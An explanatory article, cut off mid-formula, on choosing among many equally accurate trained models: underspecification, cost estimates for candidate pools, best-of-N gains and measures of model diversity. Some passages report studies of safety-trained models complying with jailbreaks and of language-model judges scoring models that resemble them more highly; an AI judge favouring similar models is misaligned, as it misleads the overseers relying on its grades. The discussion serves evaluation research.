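# Choosing among many trained models: what each candidate costs, and whether cheap candidates differ enough

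## Why one would train many models and keep one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error (the loss), changes the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. General-purpose AI models are trained in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result of pretraining is a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a narrower task or behavior, for instance on a collection of medical scans. Assistants such as ChatGPT go through several of these later stages, some using worked examples and others using rewards for good outputs. Developers call these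 later stages post-training.

A training program draws the model's starting weights at random and shuffles the training examples. Many methods also switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). A single number, the seed, determines these random choices, so two runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different weights.

Developers usually test a trained model on held-out data, a random part of the data that they set aside before training. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples (they are in-distribution), so a high score is good evidence that the model will do well on further inputs from that source. It is much weaker evidence about inputs from elsewhere (out-of-distribution inputs), which deployed models receive all the time.

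### Underspecified pipelines

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave a name to what the held-out test leaves open. They use "pipeline" for the full procedure that trains and validates a predictor. Write P for the source of the training data, and F for all the predictors that a given network could become. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss on fresh examples from P:

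R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The held-out score estimates this number. F* is the set of predictors in F whose risk is close to the lowest attainable. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many different members of F*. This matters because members of F* can generalize quite differently on inputs that don't come from P. The held-out test cannot separate them because their risks are nearly equal.

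Other researchers call much the same collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Nobody can list every model in the set for a large network, so *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a finite sample of models that pass the performance test. It suggests that practitioners choose among them by a second criterion, such as fairness or robustness.

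In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour, Heller and their co-authors trained fifty image classifiers with the same code on the same data, changing only the seed. The fifty scored practically the same on the standard validation images. On copies of those images with added blur, pixelation or altered contrast, their scores on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more. A model's rank on one kind of corruption was also a poor guide to its rank on another, so which of the fifty is best depends on the test.

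In a more recent case from speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned one released speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out clips from the same corpus, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. A developer who kept the model with the best held-out score would have kept the worst of the six on Common Voice, though this reversal may well be luck because the held-out scores were so close.

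D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures on new inputs caused by underspecification from structural failures, in which the training data lead every good predictor to make the same error. In their example, doctors tend to mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink before photographing them, so ink predicts cancer in the photographs, and a network that ignored it would score worse on the held-out test. Every member of F* therefore relies on ink. Training a thousand more models would not help, and the developer has to change the data or the objective. In the underspecified case, some members of F* have the fault, while others avoid it and score just as well on the held-out test.

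Training several models helps show whether the data force an error or the problem is underspecified. If only some of the models make the error, that is good evidence of underspecification. If they all make it, the data may force it, or the models may be too closely related to show the alternatives. A developer with a narrow pool could therefore conclude that a fault is unavoidable when one more pretraining run would have removed it.

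### Stress tests and the remedy

A stress test exposes such differences by measuring how a model generalizes to inputs chosen to be unlike the ordinary held-out set. Some stress tests score the model separately on subgroups of the data, and others use data from a new source. Others change one feature of an input that should not affect the output, and check whether the output changes.

D'Amour and Heller give an example from medicine. Their team trained several models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed, then scored them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance on the new camera varied more from seed to seed than standard validation would have suggested, so the choice of seed would matter to a clinic that used such a camera.

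The remedy is to train several candidates, run the stress test on each, and deploy the one that does best. A candidate here is any trained model that could be deployed, and the candidates together form a pool. This remedy works only if two conditions hold.

The first is that the developer can afford the candidates. This is easy for a small classifier but close to prohibitive for a leading general-purpose system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Researchers working at much smaller scale face the same constraint. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, rests most of its results on a single model, because testing one model over many episodes costs little compared with training another. To check whether its results were due to chance,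 it repeats only the last step, fine-tuning, from the same parent model.

The second requirement is that at least one candidate behaves as wanted. If one full training run in ten produces such a model, ten independent runs have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one, and thirty runs have about a 96% chance. But ten fine-tuned copies of one base model count as ten independent runs only for traits that fine-tuning determines. If pretraining has already determined the trait, all ten copies share it, and the chance of finding a good one is still 10%.

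Even a pool with a good candidate in it is of little use if the selection method picks a different one. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers worked with probes, small classifiers that read a large model's internal activity and take very little compute to train. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, and the median gain was only 0.003. The seed that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they kept. They suspect that a better mix of validation data would close some of that gap.

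A candidate can also win by luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) ranks image classifiers trained from different seeds by how often one can prove that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, and compares the scores on two separate test sets. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the scores correlated at 96.6% or more, so seeds that did well on one test set tended to do well on the other. For classifiers trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. It seems prudent to score the winner again on stress-test data that was not used to choose it.

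### What a change of seed leaves out

Most of the experiments so far varied only the seed. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this understates the range of possible predictors. A given recipe is far more likely to produce predictors from some parts of F* than from others, and new seeds keep sampling from the likelier parts. The spread they measured across seeds is therefore a lower bound on how much predictors can differ while performing equally well on the held-out test.

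To measure disagreement among equally accurate models, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) also recommends varying the training data, for instance by resampling, as well as the seeds and training settings. It treats both kinds of variation as crucial to capturing the conflicting predictions. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) warns that models of nearly equal loss may give identical or nearly identical predictions. So the number of candidates in a pool is by itself a poor measure of how much choice it offers.

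### Choosing one or averaging all

D'Amour and colleagues argue for choosing one model from F* rather than combining the pool into an ensemble, which averages the candidates' outputs or lets them vote. An ensemble often beats a typical single model. But when some members meet the developer's requirement and others fail it, an average blends the two groups in whatever proportion the pipeline produced them. If most of the pool relies on a misleading cue, the average will too. When D'Amour and colleagues averaged all fifty image classifiers, the ensemble never beat the best single classifier on pixelated images. An ensemble of full-size models also takes more compute than a single model on every query.

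A small experiment with a simulated taxi shows where each approach does well. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate an expert driver who has to complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. A formal verification tool computed each network's exact behavior and found that 82 acted identically over the five jobs. The researchers then tested five of these 82 networks on more than five jobs. The table gives the probability of finishing them all.

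| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five networks | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 |
| Best single network | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

At six and seven jobs the vote beats a random pick handsomely and ties with the best network. At eight it fails every time, while the best network still succeeds in nearly a quarter of cases. The vote does have one real advantage, which is that it needs no stress test. Someone with no idea what the new conditions will be can do worse than to vote. Someone who can test for them should choose. (There was also a third way of using the pool. Gross and colleagues let the verification tool pick, at each step, any action that at least one of the five networks would take, and found a driver that completed all ten jobs. That takes an exact model of the environment, which few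 real applications have.)

### Where candidates come from

The direct way to build a pool of candidate models is to repeat all of training, including pretraining, with a new seed each time. The other methods listed below are attempts to get similar variety with less compute.

- **Checkpoints** are copies of the weights that a developer saves during or at the end of a single run, and a branch restarts from one of them and then continues separately.
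- **Repeated fine-tuning** starts many times from one base model, with a new seed or a new data order.
- **Retrained final layers** keep the rest of the network fixed and replace only the last part, which turns its internal features into outputs.
- **Random weight changes** add noise to a finished model's weights, with little or no further training.
- **Small stand-in models**, or proxy runs, are cheap enough to train in large numbers, and the developer uses them to predict what a large model would do.
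- **Published sets of repeated runs** let researchers study pretraining seeds that somebody else has paid for: *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, draws on nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a tiny open language model, with 154 checkpoints each.

Models that take little extra compute to produce clearly do differ to some degree. The six speech models began from identical weights, so the seed could affect them only through data order and dropout (and perhaps small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic), yet they ended up 8.57 points apart on unfamiliar recordings. D'Amour and Heller report that larger image models, pretrained on 300 million pictures, varied in a pattern similar to that of the fifty classifiers when only the fine-tuning seed changed.

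Neither result shows whether these differences are the ones that matter. Six models with the same pretrained parent may differ widely on accents and still share a behavior that the parent learned in pretraining, and comparing the six would not reveal it. To find out, one has to vary the pretraining seed as well, as D'Amour and colleagues did with 100 language models, and compare the two kinds of spread on the same test. The question for each source on the list is whether a pool made with little compute contains the differences that full retraining would produce.

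## What each kind of candidate costs

### From weights and tokens to dollars

Training cost is mostly arithmetic, and two numbers are enough for a rough estimate: how many weights the model has, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. To predict a token, a network does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per weight per token, so

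C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens and C the number of operations.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use this rule to budget a suite of 1,050 small language models. Their largest have about a billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations. (They put their largest scale at 7 × 10²⁰, presumably because the models have slightly more than a billion weights.)

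Converting operations into dollars requires assuming a speed and a price. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training. If a run achieves 40% of this, each chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 per chip-hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertised rates. The billion-weight run would take about 420 chip-hours and cost about $1,100 at the lower price.

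A measured run of a larger model provides a check on the rule. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained the same 7-billion-weight model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Each run used 256 A100s (the H100's predecessor) for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 chip-hours. The rule gives 8.8 × 10²¹ operations per run, so each A100 must have run at about half its maximum speed, which is plausible for a well-tuned run. On H100s at the assumed speed, one such run would take about 6,100 chip-hours and cost $17,000, so all ten would cost $170,000.

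The rule can also give far too low an estimate. Magnusson and colleagues report about 820,000 H100-hours for their whole suite, which would cost about $2.2 million at $2.74 an hour. At the assumed speed, the rule would give only 510,000 hours even if all 1,050 models were as large as the largest, and most were much smaller. The gap could arise because small models often leave a chip partly idle and because a project's total may include failed runs. The dollar figures here that are based on the rule are best read as lower estimates.

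### The largest runs

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a statement by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used considerably less.

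A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million H100-hours on the same assumptions. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days, and renting it would cost about $190 million. Newer chips are faster but don't necessarily make the run cheaper to rent. Nvidia's B200 does roughly 2.25 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts its implied price at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price the same run would cost about $290 million, though the H100 and B200 prices come from different measures. A company that owns its chips would have different costs, and neither total includes staff or the experiments that precede a big run.

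So separately pretraining ten models, each at the 10²⁶-operation ceiling, would cost around $2 billion, just to replace one model with a better-behaved one of the same ability. The biggest runs may well exceed that ceiling. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, now due in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If this outsider's guess is right, a single candidate would cost nearly $3 billion.

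### The cheaper sources

The table below estimates the compute needed for four kinds of candidate for each of three models. For the 10²⁶ run, it assumes 500 billion active weights (those used to process each token), which implies about 33 trillion training tokens. The amounts of data for fine-tuning and for the final layer are also assumptions, and vary a lot in practice.

| Extra cost of one candidate | 1 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 7 billion weights, 210 billion tokens | 10²⁶ operations |
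|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining run | $1,100 | $17,000 | $190 million |
| Branch that repeats the last 1% of pretraining | $11 | $170 | $1.9 million |
| Fine-tune on 1 billion tokens of worked examples | $11 | $80 | $5,700 |
| New final layer, 10 million tokens of examples | 4 cents | 27 cents | $19 |

The cost of a branch depends on where it starts. A branch that repeats the last tenth of pretraining costs ten times as much as the table shows, or $19 million for the largest model.

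A saved checkpoint needs no further training, but it takes up disk space. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight model fills 14 gigabytes. Madaan and colleagues kept 21 checkpoints from each of their ten runs, for a total of 210 models and about three terabytes. To start a branch from a checkpoint, a developer must also have saved the running averages that the training program uses to set the size of its steps. These typically add two more numbers per weight, often stored at higher precision, so a restartable checkpoint is several times larger than a plain one.

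Nearly all the compute for a new final layer goes into preparing its inputs. The frozen part of the network has to process the examples once, at two operations per weight per token, and the developer can store the resulting features for every later attempt. For a classifier with two classes and 2,000 features, the layer has about 4,000 weights, so each later attempt takes almost no compute. The final layer of a language model is much bigger because it needs an output for every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and 2,000 features, it has 100 million weights, a tenth of the total in a billion-weight model.

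Changing weights at random takes even less compute. Adding one random number to each weight of a billion-weight model takes a billion additions, which a chip finishes in a fraction of a second. Most of the effort goes into testing which of the altered models still work.

The cost of training a small stand-in model falls quickly as the model shrinks. Magnusson and colleagues train every model on 100 tokens per weight, so smaller models also train on fewer tokens, and the cost falls with the square of the model's size. Their 150-million-weight models take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations each, or $26, which is 2% of the cost of a billion-weight run. A single run of 10²⁶ operations uses as much compute as more than 160,000 runs of the billion-weight model. Even so, Magnusson and colleagues saved compute by stopping the second and third of their three seeds after a quarter of the training at every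 size except the largest.

### The bill for a pool, and how reinforcement learning changes it

Suppose a developer pretrains K base models and fine-tunes each of them m times. With C_pre for the cost of one pretraining run and C_ft for one fine-tune, the pool contains K × m candidates and costs

K·C_pre + K·m·C_ft.

Using a published set of repeated pretraining runs removes the first term, the cost of pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 base models from the suite of Magnusson and colleagues and gave each one safety training with two seeds. This produced a pool of 150 models (K = 75, m = 2) and required 150 fine-tunes but no new pretraining.

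For anyone who has to pay for both pretraining and fine-tuning, the reason to repeat only the fine-tuning is that C_ft is tiny compared with C_pre. If C_pre is 100 units and C_ft is 1, ten separately pretrained candidates cost 1,010 units, while ten fine-tunes of a single base model cost 110, about a ninth as much.

That assumption was safe when fine-tuning meant training on a modest number of worked examples, but it is less safe now that developers of leading models rely on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

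The gains from this stage are large. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

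These are measures of ability, so they are only indirect evidence about compute, and Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure combines the stages. But we can work out what a large reinforcement learning stage would involve. Each token the model writes takes two operations per weight, and learning from it takes six more. For the 500-billion-weight model in the table, reinforcement learning would reach a tenth of the pretraining compute at about 2.5 trillion tokens, for example from a million problems with 100 attempts at each and 25,000 tokens per attempt. The rental bill would probably be more than a tenth of the bill for pretraining, because a model writes one token at a time, which tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

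If C_ft rises from 1 unit to 50, post-training takes half as much compute as pretraining. Ten separately pretrained candidates then use 1,500 units, and ten that share a base model use 600, so the saving shrinks from a factor of nine to 2.5. At the 10²⁶ scale, each extra candidate would cost tens of millions of dollars even without new pretraining. A developer could instead repeat only a short, late part of post-training, such as the safety training, but then the candidates share everything they learned from the earlier reinforcement learning.

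This stage may also grow. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

### Testing

The pool formula leaves out the stress tests, which account for most of the cost of the cheapest candidates. Chang and colleagues gave each of their 150 models 6,226 prompts and sampled 20 responses to each, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply the next time. That makes 18.7 million responses of up to 512 tokens each.

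The models had only a billion weights, so generating one model's responses takes at most 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is a negligible fraction of a pretraining run and about 2% of the fine-tune in the table, but more than six times the operations needed for a new final layer. Chang and colleagues then used two other language models to judge which responses were refusals, one of them with 8 billion weights. A judge of that size does eight times as much arithmetic per token as the model under test, so grading can take far more computation than answering. People can check only a sample. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses by hand, and at a minute each, labeling all 18.7 million would take one person about 150 working years.

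Ordinary benchmarks also take substantial compute when there are many candidates. Madaan and colleagues ran one round of testing on 13 benchmarks, which occupied eight chips for three and a half hours, or 28 chip-hours. That is about 0.2% of the 15,300 chip-hours used for a pretraining run. Testing all 210 of their checkpoints at that rate would take nearly 5,900 chip-hours, more than a third of a pretraining run, even though the checkpoints needed no extra training.

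### What the best of N is worth

How much better is the winner than an average candidate? If the candidates' scores are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected gain from keeping the best of N is

s × e_N,

where e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Going from ten candidates to a hundred therefore raises the gain by only 63%, while doubling the spread doubles it. A small pool of very different models can beat a large pool of similar ones.

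Suppose the pretraining seed shifts a stress-test score with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the fine-tuning seed shifts it independently with a standard deviation of 2 (both figures are invented). The scores of models that differ in both seeds then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 points. As before, pretraining takes 100 units and fine-tuning takes 1.

- Ten full runs gain 1.54 × 4.5 ≈ 6.9 points for 1,010 units.
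- A hundred fine-tunes of one base model gain 2.51 × 2 ≈ 5.0 points for 200 units.

Fine-tuning is much the better choice for someone content with a gain of 5 points. But matching the 6.9 points of the full runs would take about 2,000 fine-tunes and 2,100 units, twice what the full runs use, not counting testing. If the two spreads were swapped, so that fine-tuning accounted for 4 points and pretraining for 2, the hundred fine-tunes would gain 10 points, more than the ten full runs, for a fifth of the units. The best use of a budget therefore depends on how the spread divides between the two stages, as well as on how many units each candidate takes.

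The formula overstates the gain from a mixed pool, because candidates that share a base model are not independent in the way full reruns are. A pool of ten base models with ten fine-tunes each therefore gains less than 2.51 × 4.5. The formula also does not fit faults that are either present or absent. For those, the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one candidate is good.

A bigger problem is that part of the winner's score may be luck, so its apparent gain tends to exceed its real gain. If the test adds independent noise with standard deviation n, the winner's average apparent gain is e_N × √(s² + n²), but its average real gain is only e_N × s²/√(s² + n²).

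Noise on this scale is common. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. The same model's scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The variation was largest on two tests with 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points.

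Take the hundred fine-tunes again, with a real spread of 2 points and noise of 5. The winner will seem to be 13.5 points better than average and will really be 1.9 points better. Averaging 20 rounds of testing cuts the noise to 1.1 points and raises the real gain to 4.4, close to the 5.0 that a perfect test would allow. It also multiplies the testing bill by 20. At 28 chip-hours a round, 20 rounds for each of 100 candidates come to 56,000 chip-hours, more than three of the pretraining runs that Madaan and colleagues did. It would be cheaper to test every candidate once or twice and save the repeats for the leaders, with the risk of dropping a good model early. (Repeats also remove only the luck in the model's answers. If the test has 30 questions and they happen to suit one candidate, more sampling won't reveal it.)

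### Whether repeated pretraining can pay for itself

All this assumes that the stress test is the only reason to do extra pretraining runs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They note that the compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the stock of web text grows by only 3%, and ask what a developer should do when compute is plentiful but text is scarce.

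The researchers trained on only 200 million tokens. Repeating the text too often or making the model too large raised the loss, because the model began to memorize. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, fixed this. The loss then fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They also trained several 300-million-weight models with different seeds and averaged their predictions. Averaging just three of these models gave a loss below 3.43. The estimated limit for infinitely many of them was 3.34, or 3.27 after the researchers tuned the settings for the ensemble.

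Kim and colleagues estimate that their best recipe, which increases both the number of models and the size of each, reaches the same loss as the standard recipe with 5.17 times less text. The developer doesn't have to run all the models for every user, because distillation can train a single new model to imitate the ensemble's output. A distilled model with 300 million weights kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight.

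If this holds for large models, a developer with limited training text would already have a pool of separately pretrained models and would only need to fund the stress tests. The budget for improving ability would already cover most of the K·C_pre term. This is the best economic argument for repeated pretraining, but several things weaken it.

The runs were tiny. One 300-million-weight model that goes through the text 16 times takes about four H100-hours by the rule, and a leading model takes more than ten million times as much compute. The researchers' scaling curves predict that the savings in text persist with more data, but this is a long way to extrapolate. Those savings also require more compute. At the settings that worked best for single models, two 300-million-weight models take twice as much compute as one 600-million-weight model, because the smaller ones go through the text 16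 times and the larger one 8 times. A developer limited mainly by chips would not use the extra compute to save text.

The members of such an ensemble are also weaker candidates than a good single model. The settings that gave the best ensemble had each member go through the text more often with less weight decay, so each overfitted more than a good single model would. A developer who deployed one member would therefore give up some ability, while one who distilled them all would get their average behavior, including any bad habits most of them shared. A developer might avoid these problems by running the stress test first and distilling only the members that pass, if enough pass to make an ensemble. Kim and colleagues measured loss and ordinary benchmarks, so how a model distilled from the selected members would behave on a stress test is an open question.

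## How to measure the differences within a pool

A useful pool has functional diversity, meaning that its candidates' outputs differ on the inputs that matter. Researchers measure this in many ways, and the results can differ considerably for the same models. In the invented example below, three models answer ten questions with three options each. Errors are in bold.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
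|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |
| Model 1 | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | **A** | **A** | **B** |
| Model 2 | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | **A** | **A** | **C** |
| Model 3 | **B** | **C** | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | **B** |

Each model gets seven questions right, so the ordinary score doesn't distinguish them. Models 1 and 2 fail on the same three questions and could easily be two fine-tunes of one base model. Model 3 mostly fails on different questions.

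### Counting different answers

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate d, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. It is 10% for Models 1 and 2, 40% for Models 1 and 3, and 50% for Models 2 and 3.

This rate depends heavily on accuracy. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so d can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 2% of the time disagree on at most 4% of the test, however differently they behave elsewhere. To allow for this, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, divide by the error rate:

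scaled disagreement = d / (1 − a),

where a is the accuracy of the model under comparison. For two equally accurate models the maximum is 2. The scale still has no fixed value for "unrelated", though. On two-option questions, models that err independently score 2a, which is 1.0 at 50% accuracy and 1.8 at 90%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, fix that point at zero with a measure they call error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be

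c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

which is already 82% for two models with 90% accuracy. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In the example, c_exp is 0.58. Models 1 and 2 are right and wrong on the same questions, so κ = 1, even though they give different answers to question 10, because error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. On a short test, a single answer can also change κ a lot. Models 1 and 3 have a κ of 0.05, but it would have been 0.21 if Model 3 had got question 1 right. Geirhos and his co-authors warn that a widely used formula for the confidence interval of κ is wrong, and they instead simulate independent models to see how far κ differs from zero by chance.

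### Comparing probabilities

A model usually assigns a probability to every option, and comparing only the chosen answers discards these probabilities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two options in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models with outputs (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) choose different answers but are almost identical, while models with outputs (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) choose the same answer with very different confidence.

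The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence captures this. For distributions p and q over the possible outputs y,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log₂[p(y) / q(y)].

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. It is 0.001 bits for the first pair above and 0.89 bits for the second. KL can change when p and q are swapped, so some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from their midpoint and never exceeds one bit.

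Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compare whole language models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They record the log probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 passages of text, then subtract each model's average and each passage's average. Half the mean squared difference between two models' adjusted lists approximates their KL divergence. Open Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in their pretraining seed ended up about 0.1 bits per byte apart. Fine-tuned models were typically 0.40 from their base models.

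Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits moved it by 0.44, which is further than two separately pretrained models are from each other, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of models. Yet people routinely run 8-bit copies as cheaper substitutes for the original. This is a reason for caution about KL, which adds up every shift in probability, whether or not anybody would care about it. Like the disagreement rate, KL also tends to be lower between accurate models, since both put most of their probability on the right answer.

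Goel and colleagues designed a similarity score, CAPA, that uses probabilities, allows for accuracy and distinguishes between wrong answers. It has the same form as κ with new ingredients:

- c_obs is the average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), where o runs over the options. This is the chance that the two models agree if each draws an answer from its own probabilities.
- c_exp is p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1). Here p̄ is a model's average probability on the correct option and k is the number of options, so wrong answers agree by chance less often when there are more of them.

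CAPA can understate how similar closely related models are. Goel and colleagues prove that it stays below 1 even for identical models, and the shortfall can be large. If two identical models put 80% on the correct option of every two-option question, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the score is zero, the same as for independent models. A developer could therefore mistake copies for distinct models. The table uses the version of CAPA that gives probability 1 to the chosen answer, which avoids this problem as long as the models make some errors.

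| | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Scaled disagreement | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Error consistency | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CAPA, chosen answers only | 0.78 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Models 1 and 2 are the closest pair on all four measures. Only error consistency does not distinguish between the other two pairs, because it does not account for Models 1 and 3 making the same mistake on question 10.

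### Behavior profiles and the noise floor

For behavior such as refusing harmful requests, Chang and colleagues use their 20 responses per prompt to estimate how often each model fails to refuse. A model's list of rates across all the prompts is its profile, and the similarity of two profiles x and y is their Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The correlation r measures whether two models fail on the same prompts, not how often they fail overall. If one model complies exactly 20 points more often than another on every prompt, the two correlate perfectly even though they aren't equivalent. Prompt difficulty also inflates r. Almost any safety-trained model refuses the plainest requests and complies with the strongest attacks, so even unrelated models will correlate. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average strength of each attack and the average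 difficulty of each request, the gap in r between pairs that shared a base model and pairs that didn't more than doubled.

Sampling creates the opposite problem by making models look more different than they are. If a model complies with a prompt half the time, two responses from that model will disagree half the time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, at four temperatures (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). The verdict (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, the verdict still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic and an inconsistent judge.

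Every measure of difference has a noise floor, which is the difference it gives between two rounds of sampling from the same model. A measured difference between two candidates is meaningful only if it is clearly above this floor. The simplest way to estimate the floor is to test one candidate twice and compare the two rounds as if they came from separate models.

For correlations there is a standard correction, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

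r_corrected = r_observed / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ is the reliability of each model's profile. To estimate it, Chang and colleagues split a model's samples into two halves and correlate the two half-profiles. Each half has only half the samples, so the result r_half understates the reliability of the full set, and the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

ρ = 2r_half / (1 + r_half).

Suppose the half-profiles correlate at 0.80 for both models. Each full profile then has a reliability of 0.89. An observed correlation of 0.89 between the models becomes 1.0 after correction, so there is no evidence that they differ. An observed correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.90.

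The correction removes only errors that vary from sample to sample. A judge that misclassifies the same kind of response every time produces profiles that look reliable but are wrong. The main judge in Chang and colleagues' study put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, and an audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 28%. They also compared four models using human labels alone, and the difference between related and unrelated pairs remained. Judges can also be biased. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their language-model judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A developer who grades candidates with such a judge may choose the candidate most similar to the judge.

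### From pairs to the whole pool

One could average any of these measures over all pairs. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, instead ask how much depends on which of several equally good models a developer deploys. Let h₀ be the deployed model and let h range over its competitors, the models whose error rate is at most ε higher. On n examples,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

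discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

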